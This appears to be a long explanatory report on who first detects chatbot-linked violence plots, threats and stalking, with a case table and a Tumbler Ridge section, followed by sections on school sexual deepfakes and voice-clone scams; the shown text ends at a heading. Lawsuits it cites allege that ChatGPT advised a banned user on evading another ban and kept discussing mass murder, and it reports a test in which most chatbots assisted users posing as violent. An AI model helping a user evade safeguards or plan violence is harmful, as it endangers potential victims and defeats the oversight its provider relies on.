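Police and court records sometimes show who noticed a case first. The 13 cases below, from 2025 and 2026, all involve violence, threats or stalking by someone who had reportedly used a chatbot. Software flagged five of them first, and in six the chats were discovered only after an attack. None began with a relative, classmate or teacher reporting a plan. But these are only the cases that the news covered as AI stories, and a friend's report is less likely to get that coverage than a referral from an AI company.

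### Documented cases

| Detection route | Case | Who acted first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a system | Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | OpenAI flagged and banned the account in June 2025 but didn't tell the police | An 18-year-old killed eight people |
| Through a system | Palm Beach County, Florida, 2026 | OpenAI told the FBI about a man's threats against his ex-girlfriend | Arrest in May, guilty plea in August |
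| Through a system | Espírito Santo, Brazil, June 2026 | OpenAI told the FBI about a man's messages | Arrest on suspicion of planning to kill his son |
| Through a system | Lee County, Florida, September 2026 | Anthropic told the police about a woman's message | Arrest for a written threat |
| Through a system (the school's) | DeLand, Florida, September 2025 | School monitoring software flagged a pupil's question to ChatGPT | Arrest of a 13-year-old |
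| Through a person | Pittsburgh, 2025 | A target of a man's stalking went to court for protection | Guilty plea in March 2026 |
| Police, by chance | Paris, 2026 | Officers made a traffic stop | Terrorism charge, which the suspect contests |
| Only after the harm | Las Vegas, January 2025 | OpenAI looked up the driver once police had named him | The driver died and seven people were injured |
| Only after the harm | Tira, Israel, March 2025 | Prosecutors cited the chats in an indictment | A 16-year-old allegedly tried to stab an officer |
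| Only after the harm | Florida State University, April 2025 | OpenAI found the account after hearing of the attack | Two people died and six were injured |
| Only after the harm | Palm Springs, California, May 2025 | Investigators found chat records after the explosion | The bomber died outside a fertility clinic |
| Only after the harm | Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Investigators traced months of chatbot use | A 16-year-old stabbed three girls at school |
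| Only after the harm | Acton, Massachusetts, August 2026 | A tutor couldn't get into the house, and the father asked police to check | Officers found a mother and son dead |

In the Palm Beach case, the provider and the target each held part of the evidence. A 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about a breakup in March, and his messages soon turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. According to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, OpenAI contacted the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the county sheriff two months of his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Deputies then visited the woman to check on her. She had ended the relationship by phone because she was afraid of how he would react, and she had saved screenshots of the threats he kept sending her.

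She had also blocked him on several platforms, according to The Daily Wire, but he kept texting from new numbers, once sending only the name of her gym while she was inside. The screenshots alone might have supported a stalking charge. The chats showed what he said when he wasn't writing to her, and a deputy who read them thought he was rehearsing and planning. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that the man pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation, with two years of electronic monitoring.

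Diário do Nordeste's *Homem é preso por planejar morte de filho para não pagar pensão* (2026) dates the arrest in the Brazilian case to 19 June, though the case is often dated to August 2026, when it drew international coverage. The man intended to kill his eight-year-old son the next day, according to Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho*. Police say he wanted to avoid paying child support. The state police's cybercrime unit arrested him, according to Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026). He had been writing to ChatGPT for about two months. In *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, Diniz (2026) reports that legal experts question how much such messages can prove without the full conversation.

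It is harder to tell what the Florida woman's arrest prevented. On 26 September she allegedly wrote to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026), which draws on the arrest report, software flagged the entry, and a human reviewer judged it credible and reported it. She told investigators she used Claude like a diary. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, infers that she didn't know employees could read what she wrote. The charge concerns the threat itself, so even a conviction wouldn't establish that she meant to carry it out.

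Software from a company other than the AI provider can also flag a chat. In DeLand, a 13-year-old used a school device to ask ChatGPT how to kill a friend in class, and Gaggle, a monitoring service the school paid for, alerted the officer on campus. The boy said he was trolling a friend who had annoyed him. A school that monitors its own devices can catch misuse of any chatbot pupils open on them, even if the chatbot's provider checks very little.

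In the only case where a person clearly noticed first, that person was a target. A man in Pittsburgh stalked a series of women between May and November 2025, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1506* (2026) records his indictment that December and his guilty plea the following March. Prosecutors accused him of breaking protection orders, so at least one woman had already gone to court. She would have been reporting the stalking, though, and may not have known that he used ChatGPT. Another woman, who had reported her ex-boyfriend to OpenAI, says in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped him produce material to stalk and humiliate her (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026)).

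The Paris case fits none of the four detection routes. Le Monde, quoted in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1625*, reported that police discovered the alleged plot against the Louvre or Jewish residents after a traffic stop. The suspect says he was only curious. OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks* describes the arrest of a 17-year-old who researched explosives with ChatGPT, but doesn't explain how the police came to suspect him, so he isn't in the table.

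In the cases discovered afterwards, investigators or the provider looked for chats because they already had a suspect. The Las Vegas driver, a soldier, asked ChatGPT about explosives five days before he blew up a truck outside a hotel. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that an OpenAI investigator checked whether he had an account once police had identified him. OpenAI made a similar check after the Florida State University shooting, according to its statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In Israel, the claim that a teenager had consulted ChatGPT surfaced with his indictment, about eleven weeks after the attempted stabbing (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1490* (2026)).

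The Massachusetts case comes closest to one that a relative might have reported. A 17-year-old has pleaded not guilty to murdering his mother and 14-year-old brother. His father told police that the boy had had behaviour problems over the past year and that the family had hidden knives from him, according to CP24's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026). The district attorney said the boy had used ChatGPT to write Gothic fantasy stories that seemed to relate to threats to his family. It isn't clear whether any relative had read the stories. A reader could easily have taken them for fiction, which they may have been. The hidden knives suggest that the family was worried enough to act, but the public record doesn't show that they asked anyone outside the family for help.

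### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed five children and an educational assistant and wounded more than two dozen people before killing herself. Before the attacks, OpenAI's staff, an online friend and the local police each had reason to think she was dangerous, based on different information.

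OpenAI's software had flagged her account eight months earlier, in June 2025. After the Las Vegas explosion, the company had set up AutoInvestigator, an internal channel where software alerts investigators to users who seem to be moving towards more frightening behaviour. Her conversations included scenarios of gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police, according to a Mother Jones report excerpted in AI Incident Database's *Incident 886*. OpenAI decided not to, and banned the account.

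In an amended legal complaint, survivors, victims' relatives and the provincial government allege that OpenAI's own specialists in threat assessment and counterterrorism urged the company to report the shooter to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026). They allege that the specialists recommended this twice and that OpenAI rejected both recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI says its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral at the time.

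Both accounts could be true, since investigators may have recommended a referral and more senior staff may have decided that the case fell short of the threshold. The two sides disagree more sharply about motive. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI feared what the chat logs would reveal about its product. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told the New York Times that the company was generally reluctant to volunteer evidence that reflected badly on its technology. OpenAI said it was concerned that police questioning can distress someone who turns out to be harmless. Neither general explanation proves why OpenAI made this decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for the failure to alert the police.

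After the ban, she signed in with another account and, according to the complaint, told ChatGPT that OpenAI had closed her first one over violent content. The plaintiffs say the chatbot advised her on avoiding another ban and kept discussing mass murder with her for months, up to the day of the attack. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that OpenAI has since promised to better detect people who return after a ban. Tumbler Ridge counts as detection through a system because of the first account, but nobody appears to have noticed the danger in the second before the shooting.

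She also confided in a person, a 30-year-old from Washington state whom US prosecutors charged in October 2026 with conspiracy to murder people in a foreign country. The two had met about three years earlier on Omegle, a video chat site that paired strangers at random, and they spoke daily on the messaging service Discord in the six months before the attack. According to the FBI's complaint, quoted in OPB's *Washington resident conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say* (2026), the teenager "often spoke about planning to use guns to murder her family members and others".

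The complaint quotes messages from August and December 2025 in which the teenager compared possible targets and asked whether she would have "fans" afterwards (Holliday, 2026, *‘I shot them’*). The friend allegedly gave her advice and money and agreed to help broadcast the attack. Prosecutors also say the friend agreed not to call the police, even after the teenager wrote that she had killed her mother and brother. If the charge is true, the friend was a participant rather than a bystander. Discord also had these messages but reported them to the authorities only after the shooting.

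People around her knew less about the plan but more about her state of mind. Staff at an institution had held her as a danger to herself, and she later returned there after setting fire to her room. The RCMP said after the attack that officers had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns. They had seized guns there about two years earlier and later returned them to their lawful owner. She had left school about four years before the shooting, so teachers no longer saw her every day.

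A referral in June 2025 would have alerted the RCMP that someone its officers already knew was writing about gun violence. She had told ChatGPT that she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, which has about 2,400 residents, so finding her would probably have been easy. Police might have questioned her, searched for weapons or sent her for another assessment. They might also have concluded, as OpenAI did, that she had no definite plan. Even if police had visited her, she could have resumed her plans in the eight months before the attack. The case is good evidence that OpenAI missed a chance to intervene, but it doesn't show that a referral would have prevented the attack.

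### Why these cases give no rate

AI providers detected four of the cases in the table, and a person detected one. This ratio is not a reliable estimate of how many cases each catches, because chatbot use is easier to miss when a person makes the report. A provider's referral tells police about the chatbot from the start, but if a classmate reports a threat, detectives may never look for chats. If they do find some, they may not mention them in a press release.

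Invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that in one year reports from people stop 60 plots in which someone had used a chatbot, and providers' referrals stop 20. Half of the referrals reach the news, and all of those stories mention the chatbot. The chatbot appears in public accounts of only one in twenty of the cases that people reported. A researcher would then find

20 × 0.5 = 10 cases credited to providers

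60 × 0.05 = 3 cases credited to people

and would conclude that providers caught three times as many plots as people did, when the truth was the reverse.

Unreported interventions, such as a mother taking her son to a psychiatrist or a school arranging counselling, widen the gap. Providers' private bans also go unreported, but providers have an incentive to publicize successful referrals, especially since Tumbler Ridge.

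The table also omits nearly all referrals. OpenAI alone made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, while the table contains only three referrals that led to an arrest, counting all providers. The rest may have prevented attacks, frightened harmless people or had no effect. Attacks that were carried out are easier to find, but the related chats become public only if investigators search for them and someone releases them.

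The cases still show that a provider can alert police in another country before a suspected attack, and that a ban alone may not stop someone. They can also show how events unfolded, which is what matters for deciding whether a chatbot took the place of a human confidant.

### Do chatbots replace human confidants?

If someone tells a chatbot about a plan instead of telling a friend, the friend cannot report it. But people also tell chatbots things they would otherwise have written in a journal or kept to themselves, and things they tell their friends anyway. In those cases bystanders learn as much as they would have without the chatbot, and the chat is extra evidence that a provider, a relative or the police might find.

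*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, suggests that AI sometimes takes the place of other people as a confidant. About a third of the teenage users of AI companions had discussed something serious with one instead of with a person. But "serious" could mean an argument with a parent or worry about an exam, and the survey result isn't specific to plans to hurt anyone. Some of these teenagers may also have talked to a friend later, or might have told nobody without the AI.

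The known cases offer little evidence that a chatbot simply replaces people. The Tumbler Ridge attacker talked to both ChatGPT and her online friend over the same months, and the friend allegedly knew the plan in detail. The man in Palm Beach County sent threats directly to the woman he was describing to ChatGPT. The Massachusetts family knew something was wrong. Published accounts of the Brazilian case and of the woman who used Claude as a diary give no sign that anyone else knew, but reporters have described both people's adult lives only briefly.

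The word "diary" suggests a different substitution, in which a chatbot replaces a written journal. Only family could find a plan kept in a journal, like the one the grandmother in Everett found, but software could scan a plan typed into a chatbot before any person saw it. The effect on detection depends on whether the provider monitors the service and tells anyone what it finds.

Chatbots may also change whom people confide in. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the attacker had met the friend online, and according to prosecutors, the friend encouraged her. Someone who gets everyday company from a chatbot and approval from an online stranger could have less reason to test an idea on a classmate who might object. This is only a guess from a single case, and people planning attacks found sympathetic strangers online long before chatbots.

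Besides reporting a planned attack, a confidant can argue with the planner or say something that makes him hesitate, though only 4% of those who knew of an attack in the American school files had tried to talk the attacker out of it. Chatbots vary widely in whether they discourage users from violence. Researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots by posing as users interested in violence. According to Security Management's account, eight of them gave help in more than half of their responses. Claude was the only one that consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of responses. The researchers were acting, so the test doesn't show whether discouragement works on someone who intends violence.

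When relatives or police do get hold of chats, they may learn more than a friend could have told them. According to Marple, a web search for how to make a bomb gives almost no context, while a chat can run for pages and include reasons, names and dates. The Palm Beach deputies had two months of such messages, whereas a friend who had heard one threat at a party could have described only that threat. But the extra detail also includes fiction and fantasy, and without the chatbot's replies an investigator can't see whether the user was answering a prompt in a story.

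### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

A provider could also make relatives bystanders by telling them what its software has found. OpenAI has built two features that do something like this. It introduced the first, parental controls, in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued the company. Their son had died by suicide that April, and they learned how much he had confided in ChatGPT only when they searched his phone after his death.

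OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, if the teenager agrees. When OpenAI's software detects signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, trained reviewers look at the conversation, and the company can alert the parent by email, text message or phone notification. Parents can't read the chats. The teenager can end the link, but OpenAI then tells the parent.

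Trusted Contact, the optional feature for adults, does a similar job. The user names a contact, who must agree. Any alert the contact receives is short, encourages them to check on the user, and doesn't include a transcript.

As OpenAI first announced them, both features respond to signs of self-harm but don't alert anyone to threats against other people. The company's published procedure for those threats is to refer them to the police. In practice the two dangers overlap. The attackers in Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge killed themselves, and Brazilian police say the arrested man had written about taking his own life. An alert about suicide could therefore reach someone close to a person who was also planning an attack, but the recipient would be looking for signs of despair and might not think to ask about a gun.

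Extending the alerts to violence would be harder, because the contact may be the target. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed her mother, and the Massachusetts teenager is accused of killing his. In the Brazilian case, the user was himself the parent. A warning could save a parent who is in danger, but an unexplained one might lead her to confront her child alone. Before sending it, the provider would need to know who the user is threatening, which may not be clear from the conversation.

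Both features also depend on the user's cooperation. An adult who has decided to attack a school has little reason to name a contact, and a teenager can use an account that isn't linked to a parent's. The features are more likely to help people who are undecided or partly want somebody to notice. If leakage is a cry for help, as Peterson and colleagues suggest, this second group may not be small.

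### What study would settle the question?

There are too few attackers to test displacement by comparing those who used chatbots with those who didn't. Suppose half of the attackers who don't confide in a chatbot tell a person about their plans, compared with 35% of those who do confide in one. A study would need about 340 attackers, half in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Schildkraut and colleagues identified 378 mass shooters over 26 years, or fewer than 15 a year. At that rate, it would take more than two decades to collect enough cases, and chatbots would have changed by then.

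Threat assessment teams see far more people. In Colorado, reports to Safe2Tell alone led to 293 assessments in the 2025–26 school year. Teams in several states could ask every student they assess the same questions: whom the student told, when, and whether the student discussed the idea with a chatbot. They would also need to interview friends and relatives, since a student may not admit telling anyone, and to check chat records where the family agrees. The order of events matters most. If students stopped talking to friends after turning to a chatbot, that suggests the chatbot displaced those conversations, but if they had already stopped, it probably filled a gap.

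Such a study would miss students whom nobody reported, who are the most likely to have confided only in a chatbot. Referrals from AI providers would include some of them. For each user referred, the police could record whether a friend or relative already knew about the threat. OpenAI alone makes more than 200 referrals a quarter, so a year's records would cover hundreds of people. These records would show how often a chat was the only warning, but not what those people would have done without a chatbot.

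Only an experiment could show whether chatbots affect how much people tell those around them. Researchers could recruit several thousand young people who already use chatbots for advice and randomly assign half of them to a version that responds to serious problems by encouraging them to tell someone they trust. After six months, both groups would report whom they had told about their worst problem. Too few would be planning violence to measure those disclosures, so the trial would have to count more common ones, such as being bullied or wanting to hurt someone in anger. If the encouraged group told people more often, that would mean the way a chatbot responds affects how much bystanders hear. Measuring the effect of using a chatbot at all would require a third group that agreed to stop using one, and many of its members would probably start again within the six months.

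## Who catches sexual deepfakes and AI-assisted scams?

In a well-documented case of sexual deepfakes at an American school, students and parents revealed the images, and the official account contains no mention of a warning from software. By contrast, national child-protection figures show companies sending more than 100 reports for every one from the public. But those figures mostly count files that companies found on their own services around the world, so they are weak evidence of who notices a fake image of a classmate. In cloned-voice scams, a relative or bank employee near the target is often best placed to step in.

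### What bystanders can see

A fraudster who clones a voice has to play it to somebody, and a boy who wants to humiliate a classmate with a fake nude has to show it to people. The people who see the image can report it even if he made it with an open-weight model on his own computer, where no provider could have seen it. Someone planning an attack, by contrast, can keep the plan inside a chat until the day of the attack.

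This advantage disappears if the image stays private. If a boy makes deepfakes only for himself, or swaps them with one friend, other people may have nothing to notice, and the girl in the picture may be the last to find out.

A deepfake has usually done some harm before anyone can report it. A report can still stop the image from spreading and keep its maker from targeting more people, so it matters how long the image circulates after someone first learns of it.

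### Who finds out at school, and whom they tell

Students seem to hear about sexual deepfakes more often than adults do. In surveys by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil rights and technology nonprofit, 15% of US high school students had heard of one connected with their school, compared with 11% of teachers and 7% of parents. The groups weren't drawn from the same schools, so the figures can't show how many of the cases students knew about also reached an adult.

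More teachers now report sexual deepfakes at their schools. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's 2025 survey, 21% said someone had shared one within their school during the previous school year, up from 11% in an earlier survey. About 800 teachers took part in 2025, according to WBHM's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*, so the rise is too large to be chance. Some of it could still come from differences in the questions, or from teachers having learned what a deepfake is.

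Teenagers' own exposure appears to be even higher. In a Common Sense Media survey described in CSBA's *New survey highlights teen struggles with AI-generated sexually explicit material*, almost a quarter of teens had seen AI-generated sexual material depicting themselves or someone they knew. Most of the teens who had come across AI sexual content understood that making a deepfake of someone without permission was wrong, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes*. Many potential bystanders therefore already disapprove of these deepfakes, so those who don't report them must often have another reason for staying silent.

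Victims of deepfake nudes tell their parents less often than other young people say they would. Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes* reports that 62% of those who had never been victims said they would tell a parent, but only 34% of victims had done so. The 34% is based on few answers, because Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) found that about one teen in 17 had been a victim. Some of the other 66% may also have told a friend or a teacher. Still, the gap is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask students what they would do.

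Younger children may be speaking up less. In Thorn's *2025 youth perspectives on online safety* (2026), which covers online sexual experiences in general, preteens were less likely than in past years to tell someone or get support in person, often because they feared shame and judgement. Many young people had turned to an AI chatbot for advice afterwards. A chatbot may help a frightened child work out what to do, but it can't go to the head teacher on the child's behalf.

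Knowing how to report a deepfake does not always lead people to report one. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) surveyed 197 students, of whom 82.4% had seen a deepfake, 50.7% said they knew how to report one and 14.1% had done so. About one student had reported a deepfake for every six who had seen one. However, the questions covered all kinds of deepfakes, including those that most people have no reason to report, such as a joke video of a politician.

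Concern about classmates' reactions may also deter students from reporting. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found teachers saying that students may not report sexual deepfakes for fear of being labelled informers. This is an explanation from teachers in a single study, not a measurement of students' silence. It is consistent with research on weapons and threats, in which researchers who asked students found an unwritten rule against telling adults.

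The likely punishment may add to the reluctance to report. In the 2023–24 school year, 71% of teachers said that students caught sharing sexual deepfakes at their school were referred to the police, expelled or suspended for more than three days, according to K-12 Dive. Those penalties could deter some students from making the images, but they could also deter a friend from reporting, particularly one who sees the image as a stupid prank.

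Teachers in the study that Saha and colleagues cite also described a dilemma over whether students should keep the image as proof or delete it so that their copy can't spread. Keeping it is also legally risky, because possessing AI-generated sexual images of a minor is now a felony in some states. A school can spare students this choice by telling them to report what they saw, who sent it and where, without saving or forwarding the picture.

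### Lancaster Country Day School

The case at Lancaster Country Day, a private school in Pennsylvania, shows how much can go wrong after a student speaks up. According to the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office, two boys took photos of girls, mostly from social media, and used an AI application to make the girls look nude. They exchanged the images in a private Discord chat. The application made users wait before altering more pictures, so the boys created several email addresses to keep using it.

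In November 2023, one of the boys sent an altered image to a chat room of other students, apparently by mistake. A student in the room deleted the picture and removed him, which kept it from spreading further there but didn't stop the boys.

The same month, somebody sent an anonymous tip to Safe2Say Something, the state's tip line for schools. The tipster named a student and passed on a rumour that he possessed AI-altered nude images of other students and had sent them through Discord or another app. The school received the tip but didn't tell the police or ChildLine, the state's child-abuse hotline.

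The two sides disagree about what the school did instead. In a lawsuit, families allege that staff did little more than interview the accused boy, who denied the accusation. They also allege that staff never questioned other students, examined a device or told the parents of potential victims. Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) summarises these claims, which no court has ruled on.

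The school says it investigated and sent its findings to the state attorney general's office in December 2023, according to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026). It also argues that law enforcement already had the tip, because the attorney general runs Safe2Say, and that the office could have investigated or passed the tip to local police. If the school is right, two institutions had the tip, and each could assume the other would deal with it. Two students in the Bystander Study likewise assumed that their teachers would deal with the problem.

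The school learned more in May 2024 and reported to ChildLine on 4 June. It still didn't contact the police separately, and the criminal investigation began only because parents contacted them. According to the families' complaint, the first parent made a report on 29 May, about six months after the tip.

The number of known victims then grew. Early news stories collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1623* (2026) reported more than 20 girls as victims, and later ones more than 50. Investigators who searched Discord's records found 347 images and videos and eventually identified 60 victims, of whom 59 were under 18 and 48 were students at the school. Discord evidently held the evidence, but students had noticed the misuse months before investigators searched its records.

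The boys kept making images until May 2024, according to the database's timeline. The public accounts don't give a date for each image, so we can't tell how many girls an immediate police report would have protected. One victim's mother told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that administrators had done "nothing to stop the continued abuse".

Police charged both boys in December 2024. On 12 March 2026, each admitted 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children for making the images (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *2 Teenagers Admit in Juvenile Court to Numerous Felonies*, 2026). Later that month, a judge gave each of them six months' probation and 60 hours of community service, and ordered $12,000 in restitution for counselling (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*).

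No staff at the school faced charges. School staff in Pennsylvania are mandated reporters, who must by law report suspected child abuse. But the legal definition of abuse excluded most harm by one child to another, and the exceptions to that exclusion didn't cover AI-generated images. The district attorney concluded that staff had no legal duty to call ChildLine, the state's child abuse hotline, and asked legislators to create that duty.

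The civil case is still open. Parents and their daughters sued the school and several unnamed AI companies on 15 June 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*). The school asked the court to dismiss the case in July, and in November the families filed an amended complaint on behalf of 13 students and 18 parents. The families still don't know which AI platforms the boys used.

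### A duty for adults to report

Under a change Pennsylvania made to its law in October 2026, mandated reporters must tell ChildLine about any child sexual abuse material they become aware of, even if a minor made it, and the state forwards those reports to the police, according to Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026). The change takes effect 90 days after the signing (WHP 580, *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases*, 2026).

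Besides the Lancaster case, lawmakers had in mind one in Bucks County, where two middle school students made sexual deepfakes of 12 girls in 2025 and other students in the district shared them. Pennsylvania House Democrats, one of whom sponsored the bill, say that nobody told law enforcement in that case either, and that the delays in both cases led to more images and more victims.

The new duty should help when a teacher has seen an image or a student has described one. It is less clear what the duty requires when a school has only an anonymous rumour, as Lancaster Country Day did. The duty also applies to adults, but students usually know first. A student who would have told a trusted teacher in confidence may hesitate once the teacher has to report every such conversation to the state.

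### What child-protection hotlines count

In the United States, reports of child sexual abuse material go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* puts the year's total at 21.3 million reports. Companies sent 21,181,300 of them and the public sent 170,193, or 0.8%. More than 5,700 of the public's reports came directly from victims, over twice as many as in 2024.

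The 0.8% understates how often people notice something. If a user reports an image to a platform and the platform then reports it to NCMEC, the report counts as the company's. Companies also have to report abuse material they find, while most members of the public have no such duty. And companies report the same files repeatedly. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos they sent in 2025 were unique.

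These totals are also a poor measure of what happens in American schools. About 77% of the reports concerned uploads by users outside the United States, and five companies sent more than three-quarters of all company reports. More than 10% of the companies' reports didn't contain enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offence happened. A report from a parent who knows the school, the boy and the girl can be far more useful than an automated one.

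NCMEC linked 1.5 million of the year's reports to generative AI, but most of those had nothing to do with deepfakes. Amazon sent more than 1.1 million after scanning the data it uses to train AI models. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, explains how they came to count as AI-related. The reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI", and companies tick it for several different things:

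- an image that a user made with AI
- a written request for such an image
- a known abuse image that a user uploaded as part of a prompt
- a known abuse image in a model's training data

Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports involved AI-generated material. It had also set its software to flag loose matches, which produced a high percentage of false positives. Amazon filed at least 78% of the reports counted in the first half of 2025, but many journalists and politicians had already taken the figures for that period as proof of a flood of AI-generated abuse images.

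A better measure of misuse is the roughly 182,000 reports (about 12% of the 1.5 million) that involved offenders possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC doesn't separate these into reports from companies and reports from the public, so they don't show which group catches more.

Cases like Lancaster probably make up a very small part of these numbers. Since 2023, NCMEC has recorded just over 275 identified victims of AI-generated abuse material. The two boys in Lancaster together had 59 victims under 18, equal to more than a fifth of that total, though NCMEC's count may not include them. Either few schools have had cases on that scale, or most victims known to a school or local police are missing from the national count. The surveys of teachers make the second explanation more likely.

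Figures from Britain need similar care. The Internet Watch Foundation, the UK's hotline for online child abuse images, recorded a 26,385% rise in AI-generated abuse videos in a year, according to HEJNU's *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as global reports surge*. The Foundation had found only 13 such videos in 2024, so the rise implies about 3,440 in 2025, which is still a very large increase. But the Foundation's analysts search the web as well as taking reports from the public, so the count doesn't show who found the videos.

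### Getting an image taken down

A victim may care more about removing an image than about punishing whoever made it. The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including deepfakes. It also gave platforms a year to set up a process for victims to request removal. Its central rule requires social media companies to remove such an image within 48 hours of a verified request (Education Week, 2026).

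Only the person in the image or someone authorised to act for her can request its removal. The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information for the platform to find the image and a statement that she didn't consent to its publication. The platform must then remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against platforms that don't comply.

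Under these rules, a classmate who sees a deepfake can use a platform's ordinary report button, but she can't trigger the 48-hour removal deadline unless the girl in the picture authorises her to. The most useful thing she can do may be to tell the girl or the girl's parents where the image is. The removal process would have done little for the girls in Lancaster during the months when they didn't know about the images.

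NCMEC runs a separate service, also called Take It Down, for sexual images of people under 18. It creates a hash of each file and shares the hash with participating platforms, which can then look for copies. In 2025, the service received more than 130,000 submissions, nearly as many as the number of public reports to the CyberTipline. The submissions covered over 273,000 images and videos. But creating a hash requires a copy of the file, which the victim of a deepfake may never have had.

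Many victims don't go to the police. Falduti and Radu (2025), in *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation*, suggest that one reason is having to describe the abuse on a blank form. They built a chatbot that asks short questions about what happened, when and where, then drafts a report the victim can send to both the platform and the police. Three legal and police experts rated it well, but no victims have tried it, so the pilot can't show that it would lead more of them to report.

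### Cloned voices and fake bosses

Voice cloning has made an old scam more convincing. A caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, or someone holding that relative, and demands money before the target can think. *Governor Shapiro Signs New Digital Forgery Law, Protecting Pennsylvanians from AI Scams*, from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office, gives the example of a faked grandchild's voice. Such a fraud is now a third-degree felony in the state. A person nearby might help a target who is already on the phone, while the threat of prosecution is unlikely to.

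The Washington Post described one such case in 2023. A couple in their seventies in Regina, Canada, believed that their grandson had called from jail and needed bail money. They withdrew 3,000 Canadian dollars at one bank branch and hurried to another for more. The manager there told them that another customer had received a similar call and later learned that the voice was fake. The couple withdrew no more money. The manager had recognised the scam from their story, without needing to detect a cloned voice.

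Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee about a call in which she heard her 15-year-old daughter sobbing and a man demanded a ransom. She was at a dance studio, where another mother called the emergency number and learned that the police knew of this kind of scam, and a third helped establish that the girl was safe. Whether software produced the voice is uncertain. Either way, the other mothers could check the claim while DeStefano was too frightened to hang up.

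Scammers often tell a target to keep the call secret, which cuts off this kind of help. They can also fake bystanders. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong was suspicious of a message about a confidential payment until he joined a video call with his finance chief and other colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes. He sent about $25 million and discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office. The fake colleagues played the same role as the calm bystanders in the smoke experiment, where people who saw others stay calm tended not to report the smoke.

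A question that only the real person could answer can expose an impersonator. The same year, a Ferrari executive became suspicious of a caller who sounded like the company's chief executive and asked him which book he had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. Colleagues and relatives can agree on such a question in advance, and it works however good the imitation is.

Fraud complaints are a poor measure of how often scammers use AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes complaints from victims and people acting for them, who usually know only what they heard or saw. They may report a cloned voice as an ordinary impersonation, or blame AI for a skilled human mimic. Many failed scams also go unreported, because a family that recognizes a scam call before paying has little reason to file a complaint.

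There is some evidence that training bank staff protects customers' money. BankSafe, a course from AARP, an American organisation for older people, teaches bank employees to spot financial exploitation. When researchers at Virginia Tech evaluated it in 2019, trained employees saved about 16 times as much of customers' money as untrained ones. A few large transfers could account for much of that ratio, and the study came before cheap voice cloning. But a teller can notice that a regular customer is frightened and in a hurry without knowing how the scammer made the call. Tellers can't help customers who pay through an app at home, where only the bank's software handles the transfer.

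## What happens when someone reports misuse to an AI company?

Anyone can send a report to the large AI companies, but their buttons and forms are mostly for reporting content, such as a shared conversation or a harmful answer. Someone worried about what a friend is planning with a chatbot has to use a form meant for something else. There is little public evidence about what the companies do with reports. Most of it comes from one small test of OpenAI's form and from a lawsuit by a woman who says that she reported her stalker to OpenAI and that the company left his account open.

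### Where an outsider can report

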